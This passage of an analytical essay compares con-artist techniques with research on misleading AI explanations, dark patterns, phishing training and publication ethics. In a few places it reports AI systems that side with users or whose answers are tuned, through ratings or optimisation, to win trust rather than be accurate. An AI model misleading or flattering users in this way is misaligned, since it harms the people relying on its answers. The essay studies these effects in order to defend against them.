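- Social compliance: people learn not to question authority.
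- Herd: people relax when others seem to be taking the same risk.
- Dishonesty: victims who have done something illegal themselves are afraid to report the fraud.
- Kindness: most people want to help.
- Need and greed: someone who knows what a person wants can easily manipulate them.
- Time: people under time pressure reason less.

The 2009 report listed the principle of deception instead of kindness. That principle explained little because, as acknowledged in the report, practically every scam involves deception.

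These principles are plausible, but the evidence for them is a collection of scams that worked, and television producers chose what to broadcast. When the hustlers set up a fake recruitment agency to collect personal details, one woman refused to give hers, and the producer cut her from the episode over Wilson's protests. The series therefore can't show how often a scam succeeds, or whether it would have failed without the principle that supposedly explains it. Many of the experiments on algorithms do isolate a cause, but their participants had little to lose.

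### Which parallels are close

The table compares some of those experiments with fraud. A parallel counts as close if a fraudster uses much the same technique for much the same reason.

| Technique and study | Principle or bias | What users could have checked | Result | Parallel with fraud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Links in AI search answers (Li and Aral) | Authority | Whether the page exists and supports the claim | Slightly more trust, even with one bad link | Close if the links are false |
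| Invented user ratings (Li and Aral) | Social proof | Nothing on the page | More trust with good ratings than bad ones | Close |
| A sham AI helper (Kosch and colleagues) | Expectation, confirmation bias | Their own scores with and without it | Higher expectations, same scores | Close |
| A tool's strengths first (Nourani and colleagues) | Anchoring | The videos | More mistakes | Close |
| An explanation without race or gender (Lakkaraju and Bastani) | Confirmation bias | How the model treats people who differ only in race, if they had access to it | Far more students trusted the model | Close |
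| Empty reasons in a nutrition app (Eiband and colleagues) | Habit of accepting reasons | Whether the sentence contained a reason | More people chose the salad, in a very small study | Only an analogy |
| A chatbot that takes the user's side (Cheng and colleagues) | Liking | The other person's account | Slightly more trust | Only an analogy if nobody intended it |
| Charts optimised on past responses (Li and Yin) | Unknown | Nothing on the screen | More unequal decisions | Only an analogy |

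Authority can influence people through fear of punishment or deference to apparent expertise, but only the second applies to chatbots. In one scam, Wilson pretended to be a policeman and ordered a man to stay in his seat or face arrest. The man sat there for over 20 minutes while the hustlers drove off with his money. A chatbot can't enforce a threat of arrest, and users can ignore its answer without social consequences. Stajano and Wilson also recount how the hacker Kevin Mitnick got a police clerk to look up confidential records by using the right jargon, procedures and phone numbers. An answer full of technical terms and citations gains trust in much the same way, although the chatbot may not be pretending to be anyone.

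The comparison is simpler for social proof. Street gamblers hire accomplices to pose as winning customers, and a false rating serves the same purpose. A rating is probably less persuasive than a crowd, but it costs much less.

Fraudsters also use expectations and first impressions. The con artist Victor Lustig sold a machine that supposedly made $100 bills and took almost 24 hours to produce each one. By the time the buyer found that it produced only one or two, Lustig had a two-day head start. The early successes convinced the buyer, as the kitchen tool's early successes seem to have convinced the students who relied on it too much. The hustlers on *The Real Hustle* sold a similar gadget that supposedly added credit to travel cards. It was just a box with a battery and some lights, roughly like what participants in the sham AI experiments had.

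Of these methods, giving empty reasons has the weakest parallel in social engineering. None of the scams that Stajano and Wilson describe at length depends on an empty reason. The hustlers tell detailed false stories, such as one about a lost diamond ring or a winning lottery ticket that its owner can't cash. This fits the doubts about the photocopier experiment, because fraudsters would have little need for such stories if an empty reason were enough to get money out of strangers.

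### What a company can do that a fraudster usually can't

A fraudster has to get between the victim and something the victim trusts. The owner of a system is already in that position, so it doesn't need a false identity. The owner can also deceive people by choosing which true statements to tell them. Greene and colleagues imagine an employer whose algorithm rejects an applicant, Sally. Several explanations are correct: she would have got an interview if she had known Python, had three more years of experience, or had an MBA from a top business school. Learning Python would be easiest for her. But if the employer made money from adverts shown beside its explanations, and business schools paid the most, it would earn more by telling her about the MBA.

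The researchers simulated this with a lender and data on German borrowers, then scaled the results up to the roughly 75.5 million credit card applications made in the United States each year.

| The lender's strategy | Yearly advertising revenue |
|---|---|
| Ordinary explanations | $4.5 million |
| Prefer explanations that attract expensive adverts | $9.4 million |
| Add an unnecessary but lucrative factor to each explanation | $11.2 million |
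| Reject more applicants | $14.7 million |
| Reject more applicants and add the lucrative factor | $45.1 million |

These sums cover the entire American market, so the tenfold increase is only from about 6 cents per application with ordinary explanations to 60 cents with the most aggressive strategy. The published figures also imply that the most aggressive lender would reject about two thirds of applicants instead of one in eight, and the simulation leaves out what the lender would lose by turning away good customers. The results depend on the assumption that four of the facts about each borrower are worth ten times as much to advertisers as the rest. No such advertising market existed when Greene and colleagues wrote, and they noted that companies still rarely offered consumers explanations of this kind. Advertising alone therefore looks like a weak motive for a lender, and keeping customers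 or avoiding a discrimination claim would probably be a stronger one.

People also approach a company's system differently than they approach a stranger. Most are a little suspicious of strangers, and much security advice builds on this by telling them to beware of unexpected messages. Someone who opens a chatbot to ask about two medicines has chosen to ask and expects an answer, so advice to look for something odd is of little use.

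One design can reach every user at once, which makes even very small effects worth having. Suppose a chatbot gives ten million people one wrong answer each in a week, and a redesign makes them accept 51% of those answers instead of 50%. Another 100,000 people would believe something false. No individual could notice the change, and an experiment with a few hundred participants would almost certainly miss it. Some fraudsters also rely on scale, so this difference from fraud is one of degree. Stajano and Wilson mention that a clever gang takes a few dollars from each of thousands of credit cards instead of thousands of dollars from one, because people don't act on small losses.

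People who send fraudulent emails can count clicks and reuse the wording that worked. An app's owner can test more thoroughly by showing different versions to random groups of users, tracking what each group does for months, and adjusting the design. Companies routinely do this for honest reasons. But if they measure trust or satisfaction and not accuracy, they can end up choosing a misleading design without intending to. Training a model on users' ratings can have the same effect.

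Finally, fraud usually involves a transfer of money, and most victims eventually find out they were deceived, though some don't report it because they are ashamed or were breaking the law themselves. Someone who follows a persuasive wrong answer may never learn that it was wrong, or may put it down to an honest mistake. There may also be no theft to report, so complaints are a poor guide to how often this manipulation happens.

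### Dark patterns and pitfalls

An owner can mislead people without meaning to, so researchers distinguish deliberate manipulation from accidents. Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2019) discuss deliberate manipulation in *Dark Patterns of Explainability, Transparency, and User Control for Intelligent Systems*. They point out that making a system explainable may conflict with the interests of some of the people involved, since algorithms are often part of how a business makes money. A company under pressure to explain itself could respond with explanations that give users a false sense of security.

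*Explainability Pitfalls* (Ehsan and Riedl, 2021) adds the category of pitfalls, which are explanations that harm users although nobody intended them to, for instance by making users trust a system too much. Its example is an experiment by Ehsan and Riedl in which people watched videos of three robots crossing a field of boulders and lava to fetch food for stranded space explorers. The robots behaved identically, but two explained their actions in ordinary language, while the third displayed only unlabelled numbers, which were its estimates of how good each possible action was.

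The numbers were genuine, but they didn't show why one action was better than another, and participants didn't know what they were. Participants still took them as a sign that the robot was intelligent. Those with a background in AI associated mathematics with logical thinking, and some expected to be able to use the numbers later, though they couldn't make sense of them yet. Those without one thought the robot must be clever because they couldn't understand it. The researchers hadn't expected either reaction.

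This evidence concerns people's impressions of robots in a video, not their reliance on them, and the paper gives no figures for the size of the effect. Ehsan and Riedl note that anyone who knows about a pitfall can set it on purpose, so a company that has read their paper could easily turn this unintended effect into a technique, using unexplained numbers to impress people.

### Whether intent should matter

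Definitions of dark patterns differ on whether they require intent. The Dutch consumer authority ACM (2023) lists several. The designer Harry Brignull's definition, an interface "carefully crafted to trick users", implies a purpose, while a California law covers any interface that substantially impairs people's choices "regardless of a business's intent".

For someone trying to prevent harm, the Californian approach is better. A misleading chart has the same effect on a judge whether its designer was cynical or careless, and the first remedy is to replace it. Intent is also hard to prove. The audit of Facebook's ad explanations showed what the explanations left out but could not show why.

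Intent becomes more important after the first fix. A designer who made an honest mistake will usually correct it once told about it, and may help look for others, while a manipulator will look for another method that the new rule or test doesn't cover. Defenders who suspect manipulation should therefore vary their tests and keep some of them secret, as they would against a fraudster. They can also learn a lot from how a company responds to a known problem. If its own tests show that a feature makes people accept more wrong answers, and it keeps the feature because users like it, the pitfall is now close to a dark pattern.

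Outside laboratories, companies have given users misleading signs of quality, such as OkCupid's false compatibility scores, X's blue checkmarks and Workado's accuracy claim. OkCupid's scores are the clearest example of intent, and even they were a temporary experiment. Greene and colleagues warn about explanations designed around research into users' mental models, and none of the three cases involved one. Such an explanation would be hard to detect from outside the company because it might look like any other. The best evidence would be the company's internal test results and a record of what its managers decided to do about them.

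### What happened when a hospital trained its staff

The standard defence against social engineering is to teach people to recognise it. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian et al., 2025) reports one of the largest tests of this approach, at the University of California San Diego's hospital system. Phishing is fraud by email, typically with a link to a fake website that steals passwords. Over eight months in 2023, the hospital system sent its 19,789 employees one fake phishing email a month.

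The hospital had randomly divided employees into five groups. In four of them, anyone who clicked on the link saw a training page, either text or an interactive exercise, and either general or about the email they had just fallen for. In the fifth, they saw only an error message. The table shows how many clicked on some of the ten emails. The figures for training are simple averages of the four groups.

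| Subject of the email | Clicked, no training | Clicked, training |
|---|---|---|
| Suspended email account | 1.6% | 1.9% |
| Problem with a login | 3.4% | 1.1% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 18.3% |
| Dress code | 30.0% | 27.1% |
| Holiday policy | 31.0% | 30.8% |
| All ten emails | 13.8% | 12.0% |

Training reduced clicks by 1.7 percentage points on average. The effect is statistically significant, but the choice of email affected click rates far more. Over the eight months, 56% of employees clicked at least once, including many who had not clicked on several earlier emails.

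A small reduction is especially disappointing for phishing because an attacker may need only one victim to get into a network. If a gang writes to 20 employees who decide independently, the average click rates above imply that the chance of at least one clicking is 95% without training and 92% with it.

The result was weak partly because few people took in the training. Employees saw it only after clicking, so each month about 90% of them saw nothing. Over half of the sessions lasted less than ten seconds, and people completed only 24% of them. Those who had finished an interactive session were 19% less likely to fall for a later email than those who had seen one without finishing it. That might be because the exercise taught them something, or because more careful people finish exercises. People who finished several text-only sessions did worse later, though they had to fail several times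 to see that many.

The hospital also required everyone to take a general security course each year. People who had taken it recently clicked about as often as people who had taken it long ago. There was no untrained group to compare them with, but if the course had protected people for only a few months, those who had taken it recently should have clicked at least somewhat less often.

The study covers one organisation and counts clicks, not stolen passwords, but its findings are consistent with other large experiments it reviews. One followed 14,000 employees of another organisation for 15 months and found that training made people more likely to click. In a later one, training worked no better than an email warning of consequences for failing future tests, which suggests that training helps more by reminding people of the threat than by what it teaches.

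This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to teach people to resist persuasive AI. Early laboratory studies of phishing training had much more positive results, probably because volunteers spent several minutes on material that busy employees close immediately. Laboratory tests of training for AI users may be too optimistic for the same reason. The hospital study also didn't measure whether training made people ignore genuine emails. That omission would matter more with AI, since most of a good chatbot's answers are worth following.

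The hospital result is too pessimistic a guide to training people to reject wrong answers, though, because one click can expose a whole hospital, while one wrong answer usually harms only the person who believes it or the people that person makes decisions about. If training cut the number of wrong answers people accepted by an eighth, as it cut clicks in the hospital study, it would prevent roughly an eighth of the harm, which could be worth a few minutes of people's time.

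### Checks that don't depend on the user's judgement

Ho and colleagues think organisations with limited budgets would probably do better to spend on technical safeguards. They did not test any, but some should work. A password manager, for example, stores each password with the address of the site it belongs to. On a fake banking site the address doesn't match, so the software doesn't fill in the password, even if the page looks convincing and the user notices nothing wrong. Stajano and Wilson similarly advise engineers to design systems that stay safe when users fail to recognise an impostor.

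Explanations are harder to protect than passwords. A password manager only has to check whether two web addresses match, but no software has a list of correct answers to everything people ask a chatbot. Software can still check whether a cited page exists, as Rao and colleagues' link checker does, or whether a quotation appears on it. Cryptography can show that an explanation came from the model that made the decision. These checks would stop the crudest deceptions but not subtler ones, such as true statements chosen to mislead.

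The other defence is to verify a claim through a channel that the suspected manipulator doesn't control. Early episodes of *The Real Hustle* advised viewers to ask a supposed policeman for his badge and ring the number on it. Stajano and Wilson point out that a fraudster can print an accomplice's number on a fake badge, so it is safer to look up the police station's number in the phone book.

The equivalent mistake is to ask a chatbot whether its own answer is right, or to read its summary of a source instead of the source. Asking a second chatbot is better, but both may rely on the same web pages. For the question about medicines, the equivalent of the phone book would be a pharmacist or the printed leaflet in the packet. This advice is sound, but people use chatbots to avoid that kind of checking, and most participants in Kim and colleagues' experiment never opened a source even when it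 was one click away. Independent verification is realistic only for a few important decisions.

An incomplete check can be worse than none if it reassures a wary person without covering the real risk. In Las Vegas, Wilson posed as a parking attendant and met a driver who had been ripped off before and so refused to let him park the car. Wilson suggested that the driver park it himself in front of the restaurant, where he could keep an eye on it. The driver did so, gave Wilson the keys when asked, and went in to eat, and Wilson drove the car away. A row of links or a token argument against an answer could give a wary user the same false reassurance.

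An auditor with access to the model can check it on users' behalf. Users then don't have to spot the deception themselves, but they do have to trust the auditor, who needs to be independent of the company in practice.

### Whether researchers should publish methods of manipulation

Every experiment that shows how to mislead people also gives some help to anyone who wants to mislead them. Researchers on dark patterns think the benefits have been greater. In *Mobilizing Research and Regulatory Action on Dark Patterns and Deceptive Design Practices*, Gray, Gunawan and colleagues largely credit academic research for the growing legal scrutiny of such designs and the sanctions against them. They have some reason to rate their own field's influence highly, but regulators do need someone to document a practice before they can act on it. Stajano and Wilson make a related argument for studying fraud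 openly because, in their view, con artists already understand victims much better than security engineers do, so engineers have more to learn.

The case for restraint starts from a difference between people and software. When researchers find a flaw in a program, they can tell the maker, wait for a repair, and then publish with little risk. Nobody can repair deference to authority. A published method of exploiting it may go on working for years, and warning the public may not help much. *The Real Hustle* began exposing street gambling scams in 2006, yet in 2009 Stajano and Wilson reported that the gangs were everywhere in London and people were still losing money to them. (There might have been even more victims without the programme.)

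Whether to publish research on these methods depends largely on who would learn something new from it. A large company can test designs on its own users and has little need for academic papers. Fraudsters and small firms might gain more, but secrecy would not delay them for long, since optimising explanations cost Li and Yin only a few hundred dollars. Regulators, journalists and users usually have no data of their own, and without published studies they may not know what to look for. On balance, this favours publishing what researchers did and how large the effect was.

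It is a weaker argument for releasing everything needed to repeat the manipulation, such as a trained model of users' reactions or a set of charts that reliably mislead people. Li and Yin's policy of sharing these only with approved applicants is reasonable, although it makes the work harder to repeat and someone has to decide who qualifies. Ho and colleagues show that a study can be convincing without such materials. Their hospital's contract with a training company prevented them from printing the fake emails, but they gave the subject of each one, how many people received it, and what share clicked.

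Researchers should still publish their results in full. Fan and colleagues found that people trusted right and wrong answers almost equally, but only their detailed figures show that this depended partly on which ratings they counted. If they had withheld those figures as too dangerous, readers would have overestimated how easily AI misleads people.
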